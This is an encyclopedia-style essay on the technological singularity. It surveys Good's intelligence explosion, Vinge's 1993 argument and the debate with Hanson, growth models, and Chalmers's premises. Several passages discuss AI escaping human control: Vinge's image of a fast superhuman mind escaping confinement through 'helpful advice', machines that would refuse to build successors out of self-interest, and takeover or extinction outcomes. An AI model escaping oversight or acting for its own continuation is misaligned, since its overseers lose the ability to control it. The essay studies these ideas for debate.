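# The technological singularity: whether superhuman intelligence would end human-paced change

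## What people mean by the technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which superhuman minds drive technological change and human experience no longer helps predict what comes next. Most writers expect those minds to be machines, though some also allow for people with enhanced brains or people working in close union with computers. Writers usually call such a mind a superintelligence, meaning that it far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

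The name comes from mathematics and physics. A mathematical singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a usable value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Physicists use the word for places such as the centre of a black hole, where their equations break down. Writers on technology have drawn on both meanings, which is one reason they often misunderstand each other.

### History of the word

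In *John von Neumann* (1958), a memorial article for his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on as before. Ulam does not mention superhuman minds in the passage. Later writers credit von Neumann with the word "singularity", but Ulam does not record which of them chose it.

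In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

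Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, applied Ulam's word to Good's machines. He recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and he put the idea into print in a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces both. In *Omni*, Vinge compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, a transition that nobody can see through, and said it already haunted science-fiction writers. He wrote that an author setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

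Vinge gave a longer account ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to have been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

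The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He presents the singularity as the result of a long acceleration that anyone can chart, and predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

### Three schools and three senses

In a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, complained that people were using the word "singularity" to mix together three separate ideas. Each idea has a modest form and a strong one.

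Yudkowsky calls Kurzweil's school "accelerating change". Its modest claim is that technology speeds up its own development, so people who judge by the recent past expect too little change in the future. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions, including AI, with fair precision.

The "event horizon" school is Vinge's, and by Yudkowsky's account it has the original claim to the word "singularity". (An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and no light from inside it can get out.) It holds that human brains have produced all technology so far, so a world containing better brains would differ from ours in kind and be stranger than most science fiction. The strong form holds that such a world is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the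 world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move would have to play chess at least as well as it did.

Yudkowsky subscribes to Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion". Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of the idea, if each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, improvements multiply as in a nuclear chain reaction and produce superintelligence before reaching any physical limit.

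The three modest claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. A forecaster might extend Moore's law, the long-running regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. A strict follower of Vinge would object that nobody can predict what such minds will do, and a strict follower of Good would object that progress should outpace the old trend once machines do the designing. Evidence for one school can therefore count against another. For example, a smooth, predictable rise in AI's abilities would fit Kurzweil's view better than Vinge's.

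In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses of the term, from the weakest claim to the strongest. In the loose sense, a singularity is any accelerating technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, which Chalmers adopts, it is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity.

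Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster processors speed up the designers, who then produce still faster processors. Either could happen without the other. For example, a machine might think a thousand times faster than a person without having better ideas. If both explosions continued without limit, together they would produce a singularity in the strict sense, but Chalmers expects the laws of physics to stop the process first. He keeps the name because speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range in a short time.

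Later writers differ in which of these meanings they use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) borrows Good's phrase but focuses mostly on the outcome, in which AI that can stand in for human researchers would compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity, but he described one continuous curve with no decisive tipping point, which fits only the loose sense.

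Critics also dispute different senses of the term. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), mentions two kinds of critic. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the core sense, particularly the assumption that growth could keep speeding itself up for long. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology", whose effects may be as large as the internet's but slow enough for societies to adapt. If they are right, there will be no singularity even in the loose sense.

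### Three kinds of growth

Much of the dispute is about the shape of the growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord retells an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now run on machines twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … equals four, so in theory infinitely many doublings would fit within four years.

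The table sets this case beside a linear and an exponential one. All three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no value |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | −0.67 |

The columns match at the start and after two years, so measurements taken only at those times could not distinguish them. By year ten the exponential quantity is more than five times the linear one, but it stays finite however long it grows. The hyperbolic column follows the formula 4/(4 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. The formula is undefined at t = 4, where it divides by zero. After that it gives negative values, such as minus two-thirds at year ten, which are impossible for a computer's speed.

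One equation covers all three cases. Write A for the quantity, say the capability of an AI system, and let its rate of change be

dA/dt = kAʳ

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly the quantity feeds its own growth. With r = 0 growth is linear, with r = 1 it is exponential, and with any r above 1 it is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date. (In the table's last column r is 2 and k is ¼.) Economists like this equation because one number, r, separates the tame cases from the explosive ones.

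Ord points out that this leaves out growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. If the rate of change of A is A multiplied by its own logarithm, for instance, A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but finite at every date. Kurzweil, the writer who did most to popularise the singularity, preferred this version because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge, so he does not believe in a mathematical singularity. Genewein and colleagues observe that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, but that people now use the word for the outcome of any rapid take-off in AI.

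### What it means when a formula reaches infinity

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. They expect the model to stop matching reality before then. Models of exponential growth can fail in the same way. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially at first, and an equation for their growth can safely ignore crowding while there are few of them. But crowding has some effect from the beginning, and eventually it dominates and the curve flattens into an S. Physicists likewise treat a singularity as a sign that some effect missing from their equations must take over before that point.

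A well-known case of this kind reached its predicted date on 13 November 2026. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbolic formula to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. The formula essentially divides 179 billion by the number of years left until a critical date, and the date that best fitted the data fell in late 2026. The formula fitted the data well, and its forecasts were good at first. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it did better than many demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s. From about 1993, the real population began to fall behind the formula. The birth rate today is a little under half what it was in 1960. For one year before the critical date, the formula gives 179 billion people, but the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

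Von Foerster had not believed in the infinity either. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to the problem of population growth. The episode is a fair warning that a curve can fit two thousand years of data and still give a false end date. The pattern broke because of a change in how many children people had, which the equation did not include.

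A model that fails at infinity can still be useful for understanding the years before. Ord notes that AI capability might level off only after rising by many factors of ten, and a hyperbola could describe most of that rise well even if it held for only a short time. How high the real curve goes before it levels off depends on facts about computers, research and the physical world rather than on the infinity in the formula.

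### The claim in two parts

Leaving infinity aside, the technological singularity is a claim about how new technology gets made. The claim has two parts, and people often mistake one for the other when they argue about it.

One part of the idea is that after the singularity, change would no longer happen at a human pace. Today new technology arrives about as fast as people can think, run experiments, build things and make decisions. Faster tools help, but somebody still has to read the results and choose what to try next. If machines did all of that, the limits would instead be things like how long it takes to build a factory or for a drug to act on a patient.

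The other part is that people would no longer direct the change. They would not choose its aims or judge its results, and they could not stop it if they disliked where it was going.

Vinge expects progress to become much faster and describes a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Good was less sure that control would be lost. In his best-known sentence, he calls the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

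Either the end of human-paced change or the loss of human direction could happen without the other. AI systems might get through fifty years of medical research in five while health ministries and hospitals still decided which diseases to work on and which treatments to allow. Governments and firms could also gradually hand over their decisions to machines while technology advanced no faster than it did in the twentieth century.

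They also affect each other. Ord's list of measures for AI systems that help build their successors includes a cap on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at set levels. If governments or companies could enforce such limits, people would choose the pace, and change would outrun them only as far as they allowed.

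## Vinge's argument that superhuman minds end the human era

Vinge thought that people would lose both the pace and the direction of change, and his 1993 paper is the best-known argument for expecting this soon. He did not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Science has several ways of producing a mind more capable than a human one, and at least one of them will probably work within thirty years.
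2. People can think ahead, so they solve problems far faster than natural selection does. Superhuman minds would outpace people in the same way.
3. Superhuman minds could create still more capable minds, each sooner than the last.
4. People's models of the future come from a world run by human minds, so the models fail once other minds run it.
5. Competition ensures that somebody will build such minds if anybody can.

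### From better hardware to superhuman minds

Vinge named four ways a superhuman mind might arise. Researchers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. The link between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. He was more confident because only one of these routes has to work. But he wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so they could all fail together.

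He also based his dates mainly on hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Nobody knew how much more it had to improve to match a brain, because nobody knew how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in August 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of a brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would catch up in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do much more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, starting in 1992, it takes about 20 years to close a gap of a thousand, which gives 2012, and about 66 years to close a gap of ten billion, which gives 2058. The first date is within Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, but the second is almost three decades after it.

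A mind also needs software, and Vinge expected its development to involve many false starts. He therefore thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He considered it easier to start from people, because their brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems, and called this approach intelligence amplification. He wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

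### The comparison with natural selection

Vinge wrote that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, because they can often test ideas in their heads while natural selection has to test each variation on living creatures. Someone crossing a frozen lake can picture the ice breaking and walk round it, whereas natural selection might need many generations of drowned animals to produce a fear of thin ice. Vinge expected machines that ran such simulations much faster than brains to open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. Like Good, he thought these machines would design better ones, and he saw no reason why that should not happen at shorter and shorter intervals.

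In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes, Vinge imagined the transformation taking only hours. He based this partly on humans' rise within the animal kingdom and partly on the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet within minutes.

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to examine the idea more critically. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week debate followed on an email list.

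Hanson himself objected mainly to the timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology, but Vinge was suggesting that this could happen within a few years. Hanson read the comparison with natural selection as a claim that progress speeds up when processors do, and he thought history counted against it. Growth had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains ran no faster. During the twentieth century, computers became vastly faster, but growth barely sped up.

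A selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserves some of the posts from the email debate. Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested that computers had not yet affected growth much because their combined power was still small compared with that of the world's human brains. If it became thousands or millions of times greater than humanity's, the ability to solve problems might rise by a similar factor. Hanson replied that even if total computing power were what mattered, its current growth would give a doubling perhaps every two years, which might still be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

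Vinge never gave the analysis Hanson wanted. He restated the comparison, called a very fast transition plausible, and said he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but would not elaborate on or defend them. That criticism seems fair, because the rise of humans is evidence that a new kind of mind can speed up change enormously, but one past case is not enough to calculate the size of the next jump.

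### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge believed that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so he expected the work to continue even if all the world's governments were terrified of the result. He thought a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban (2024) recalls agreeing with him in a 2008 interview that attempts to suppress research might only push it into places that are harder to control.

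Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely from outside. Vinge doubted this would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Ten years of planning by the prisoner would take about five minutes of the captors' time, and the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that led to an escape. Vinge was equally doubtful about building rules into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would also make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version.

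This is a strong argument against one country or company stopping alone. It is weaker against an agreement whose members can check on each other, since fear of losing to a rival drives the race. In his 1998 replies, Vinge described two states that each believe the first to reach superintelligence will win permanently. They spy on each other, the race speeds up, and in the final hours both take enormous risks. He thought this might cause human extinction.

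Vinge also thought that people had some influence. He wrote in 1993 that people still set the initial conditions and that small things can start an avalanche, although people may not know which nudge is the right one. By 1998 he had become wary of his own attraction to the idea of the singularity. Yudkowsky had argued in the discussion that the singularity was both good and practically certain. Vinge wanted to agree, but noted that many successful ideologies have made both claims, whether or not they were true.

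### Signs that it was not coming

Vinge also described what people would see if he were wrong. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. Computers would be very powerful by then, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted something very similar in his 1969 book, *The Coming of the Golden Age*. Vinge pointed out that Stent himself had said the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast.

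In 1998 Vinge suggested a more specific way the singularity could fail to happen, which he jokingly called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. The best possible performance of software might rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, which means it would improve by the same amount each time that power doubled. A thousandfold increase in hardware power would then improve software by about ten equal steps, and another thousandfold increase would add only about ten more. Exponential growth in hardware would therefore produce only linear growth in what computers could do. Vinge did not claim that this was true, and admitted that he had no measure of how effective software is.

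He did take seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. In the email debate, he ranked a very sudden singularity, growing out of networks of many small computers, as the most likely future. He ranked no singularity second, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he called such a future the Age of Failed Dreams, but he still considered the singularity the most likely outcome barring a catastrophe.

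Vinge warned that famous software disasters would not show whether a singularity was coming, because some would happen on the way to one too. He thought it more useful to watch how people build large systems. He would bet on failure if programmers still specified every step, and on the singularity if they turned to looser, more biological methods whose results nobody could fully determine in advance. Today's leading AI systems are much closer to the second case, since their developers train them on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line.

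The novelist Bruce Sterling had lost patience by 2004, remarking that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible (Long Now Foundation, 2004). But 2005 was only the start of Vinge's predicted window, and Vinge (2010) said he was keeping to the same dates.

### Whether a smarter mind must be unpredictable

Vinge often called the world after the singularity unknowable, and he compared people trying to understand it to goldfish trying to understand people. In his replies to Hanson's commentators, he noted that they had criticised this claim more than any other.

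Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish cannot think abstractly about anything, whereas people can, and already have sciences that deal with minds quite unlike their own. Finney thought that even insects do better than the comparison suggests. A butterfly has a crude built-in model of the world in which large animals are dangerous. It doesn't know why anyone would collect butterflies, but it flies away from a collector, which is often all it needs to do. People might likewise get a few simple things right about minds far beyond theirs.

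Chess shows how much can stay predictable. Players have ratings, and the standard formula for a stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the two ratings and a draw counts as half a point. Suppose a program is rated 800 points above its human opponent. Then E is about 0.99, so the program should score about 99 points in 100 games. A spectator who barely knows the rules can safely bet on it.

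Suppose a strong player watches the game and guesses each of the program's moves correctly half the time. If the program makes forty moves, the chance of guessing all of them is one in 2⁴⁰, or roughly one in a trillion. The spectator can be almost certain of the result and still have almost no chance of predicting every move.

The forecast works because the spectator knows what the program is trying to do and that it is good at it. Vinge used similar reasoning to make a bold prediction about superhuman minds when he suggested that, after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if a person could state it and objectively measure success.

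Several commentators looked for things that would hold whatever the new minds wanted:

- **Selection.** If many kinds of mind exist, the kinds that are better at surviving and making copies of themselves should become more common. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message from July 1998, Hanson proposed imagining a "zoo" of possible minds and working out which ones such pressures would favour.
- **Scarcity.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected ordinary economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of superhuman minds that compete with each other. Max More, another philosopher, pointed out that even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others to change the world.
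- **Physics and mathematics.** The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that no machine, however clever, is likely to send signals faster than light or make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Mathematicians have also proved that some computing problems have no efficient solution. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach.

These limits leave a great deal open. The speed of light prevents a superintelligence from reaching the Andromeda galaxy within two million years, but it doesn't determine how that superintelligence would treat people, which depends mostly on what it wants. Bostrom expected it to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. They could foresee quite a lot, but only if they had given it the values they intended. He also saw a practical problem with Vinge's claim, because if nobody could know anything about the world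 after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well.

In his reply, Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though he still leaned towards the strong claim. He was prepared to defend a weaker version, that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had also come to think that a superhuman mind might have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's, supported by an extraordinarily good intuition. Damien Sullivan, another participant, observed that companies already work somewhat like this, since a chief executive can make decisions about building a Boeing 747 even though no single person fully understands one.

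Hanson said this mostly satisfied him. The weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it supports the argument less, because people can still plan for a future they only partly understand.

Michael Lorrey asked who would find the future unpredictable. He argued that people whose own intelligence was rising would see further ahead as they went, so for them the singularity would recede like a horizon. Vinge agreed that "horizon" suited people who became superhuman themselves, but he kept "singularity" because he doubted that they would still be the same people. He wrote that a child develops from an embryo, but it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo with improvements.

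### From extinction to a golden age

Vinge thought the results for people could be "pretty bad". Humanity might die out, but he could imagine worse outcomes. A world run by superhuman minds might still use minds of human ability as components. Some might only process signals. Others might seem quite human, yet be so narrowly devoted to one task that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital. These minds might be the closest thing to humanity left.

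Vinge found some hope in a rule he remembered Good proposing, to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it, since it is hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it. By 2007 he had thought of one possible reason to follow it. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he expected wise machines to keep people as a backup, because people can function without massive connections to each other. When someone asked how long machines would be smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them, he said "about four hours."

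The other extreme is a golden age in which progress continues. People become their own successors, and remembering where they came from makes them less unjust. Those who prefer not to change are treated kindly, and may even appear to be the masters of godlike servants. Everyone can live as long as the universe lasts.

Even this prospect troubled Vinge, who thought that a mind that never grew would start repeating itself after a few thousand years. To live much longer it would have to become something greater, and he wondered what sympathy the later being could have for the person it had once been. He also expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink to suit the problem. He thought that ideas of good and evil would not fit such a world, because they assume separate, unchanging minds that can exchange only a little information through words.

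He probably took this too far. Merging minds would complicate blame, promises and property. If two people became one, for example, it is unclear whether the new person would owe the debts of both. But pain would still be bad for whoever felt it, and Vinge was using ordinary moral ideas when he described the enslaved minds as a horror. He expected some kind of ethics to survive, perhaps with rules that distinguish self from other by how much information passes between them.

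In a 1996 essay attached to his replies, Vinge described a gentler form of competition. Bacteria pass genes between very different types, so a strain that loses out may still contribute to later solutions. When a company fails, its employees usually take what they know elsewhere. Vinge hoped that superhuman minds would compete like this, with the losers absorbed into whatever came next. He thought such a world need not be cruel, though it would frighten most people because it would take away the idea of a lasting self.

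## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Vinge took from Good the idea that superhuman machines would build still better ones, and neither argued for it at length. Good gave it a few sentences in a long paper that is mostly about memory and meaning. As Chalmers spells out the reasoning, a machine that is better than people at designing machines could design one better than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it could therefore design one better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on.

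Good answered two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by gradually acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought Bowden had overlooked the explosion. In Good's view, a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but engineers who could build one could probably reach ultraintelligence for twice the cost, though he gave no reason for thinking the step so small.

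People often drop Good's proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Chalmers leaves it out when he quotes the passage, and so does Awret (2012) in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on Chalmers's paper. The proviso doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, because a disobedient machine could also design successors, but it does affect whether people could then leave inventing to the machine. Good's paper begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. Citing an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, Good suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, or one "megakeynes", but he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

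### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers broke the argument into steps so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. By AI he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

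1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research.

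The symposium produced 26 commentaries. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted sceptics, but only three of them had engaged with his premises in detail.

### Support for human-level AI

Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain, like every other organ, seems to be a machine, meaning a system of parts that follow laws. People are getting steadily better at simulating such systems. A close enough simulation of a brain, called an emulation, would behave much as the person does, so it would be human-level AI.

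Some philosophers and scientists deny that a computer could do this. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes, since the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle objects that a system might behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this problem by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it understood the work.

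Other critics thought an emulation would leave out something essential. According to Awret, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain does not work by computation, and Francis Heylighen, who studies cybernetics, argued that it is inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers answered that engineers could give an AI a robot body and place it among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings as well. Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, doubted that anyone could copy something as complex as a brain within the time allowed. Chalmers replied with a rough estimate that simulating cells and their connections would take most of this century, any remaining structure another century, and the body and its environment a third. This long schedule makes the premise easy to accept, but it does not support Vinge's much earlier dates.

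The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in this. Intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of suitable planets, but anyone who wonders about it must live on one of them, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours and we could have existed without it. Chalmers still took the evolutionary argument seriously, but treated it as secondary to emulation.

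### From human-level AI to something better

The case for the extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having a baby is the usual way to create human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible. Emulation has the same limitation, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. So the argument Chalmers trusts most for his first premise gives the least direct support to the extension premise. He suggests that engineers could run emulations faster, modify them, or study them to find a better method.

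Machine learning is more promising, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Developers built today's leading AI systems with machine learning and have repeatedly made them more capable in these ways, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, doubted the argument. According to Awret, he objected that hardware breakthroughs come in unpredictable jumps, so nobody can count on the next one. McDermott also argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would then find new methods of their own. His reply seems right for the extension premise, since it would be a strange coincidence if people could build machines as clever as themselves but no cleverer.

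### Why the size of each gain matters

The amplification premise is harder to defend. Suppose the most intelligent people score 100 on some scale, and the best machine they can build scores 110. Good's reasoning implies that this machine can build one that scores more than 110, but the new score might be only 110.1. Successive machines would reach superintelligence only if the gains stayed large enough to add up to it.

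Chalmers therefore relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Write G(x) for the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) for the intelligence of the best system that x can create. The thesis is that whenever a is more intelligent than b,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

In the example, the machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its human designers. The best machine it can build must therefore score at least 1.1 times as high as the best they can build, or 1.1 × 110 = 121. The same step then raises 121 to 133.1, and each later machine scores 10% more than the one before.

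Chalmers also considers the case where the thesis fails and each gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on). The table compares the two cases.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (people) | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 20 | 673 | 121.4 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

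If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than people and each later generation improves by the same percentage, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. If the percentage gain instead halves with each generation, every machine is still more intelligent than its designer, as Good said it would be, but none reaches 122 on a scale where people score 100.

Gains can also shrink without intelligence reaching a limit. If the first generation gained 10%, the second a half of 10%, the third a third of 10%, and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level. But it would take more than 600 generations to double, and about 60 billion billion to increase a hundredfold. Showing that machines could go on improving for ever is therefore not enough to establish that there would be an intelligence explosion.

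McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which rules out such a series. That makes the argument valid, but Chalmers accepted that critics could question whether machines could keep producing such generations. He thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it, as the philosopher David Thorstad later did.

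Awret credits one commentator, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, with suggesting that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers instead answered another of Aleksander's claims, that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design a better one. He pointed out that machine learning and artificial evolution might produce intelligence in a quite different way from ours.

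### The evidence for proportionality

Chalmers's main evidence is that small differences between people can lead to large differences in what they design. He compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing also had unusual training and interests, and other people were working towards computers at about the same time. Also, the thesis is about how intelligent the resulting machine is, and the first computers were not intelligent.

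Chalmers also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the highest possible level of intelligence. This is a good reason to expect that much more intelligent minds are possible, but we can infer little from it about how hard each step towards them would be.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++ because, in the theory of computation, a machine of one class cannot create a machine of a more powerful class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which leaves plenty of room in that class for something more intelligent than Einstein.

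A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley parodied Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may limit the gains. AI designers can change the machine's "brain", so they may escape that limit. But the parody shows that the form of Good's argument cannot establish an explosion without facts about how design ability grows.

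The argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers admits that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to scales that fit our ordinary sense of "far more intelligent."

Chalmers gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume intelligence is a single thing. It needs only an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. If better programmers build still better programmers, programming ability will explode. Scientific ability might rise too, but wisdom might not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be centred on humans and will distort what it measures. Chalmers answered that an explosion in such a measure would still matter a great deal, because the measure would capture something people care about.

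### What could stop it

People or machines might be able to build better machines and still not do so. Chalmers divides the possible defeaters into two groups:

- **Situational defeaters** are unfavourable circumstances, such as a global war, an accident with some other technology, or a shortage of energy or money.
- **Motivational defeaters** are a lack of desire to go on or a desire to stop. People might lose interest or forbid the research. Machines might refuse to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they saw that successors would not be in their interests.

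Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he is far from sure any will occur. When he discussed this at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. He also considers a single AI+ that is strongly motivated to create better successors. It might make a singularity inevitable if it were the first AI+, though any that already existed might be able to stop it.

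The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity may destroy itself first through disease, weapons or damage to the environment. Chalmers leaves that possibility open, since he claims only that superintelligence will arrive if nothing of this sort happens. This condition makes his conclusion easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. A shortage of resources is an especially awkward case, because most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of something, though Chalmers expects energy to last for many generations of AI+.

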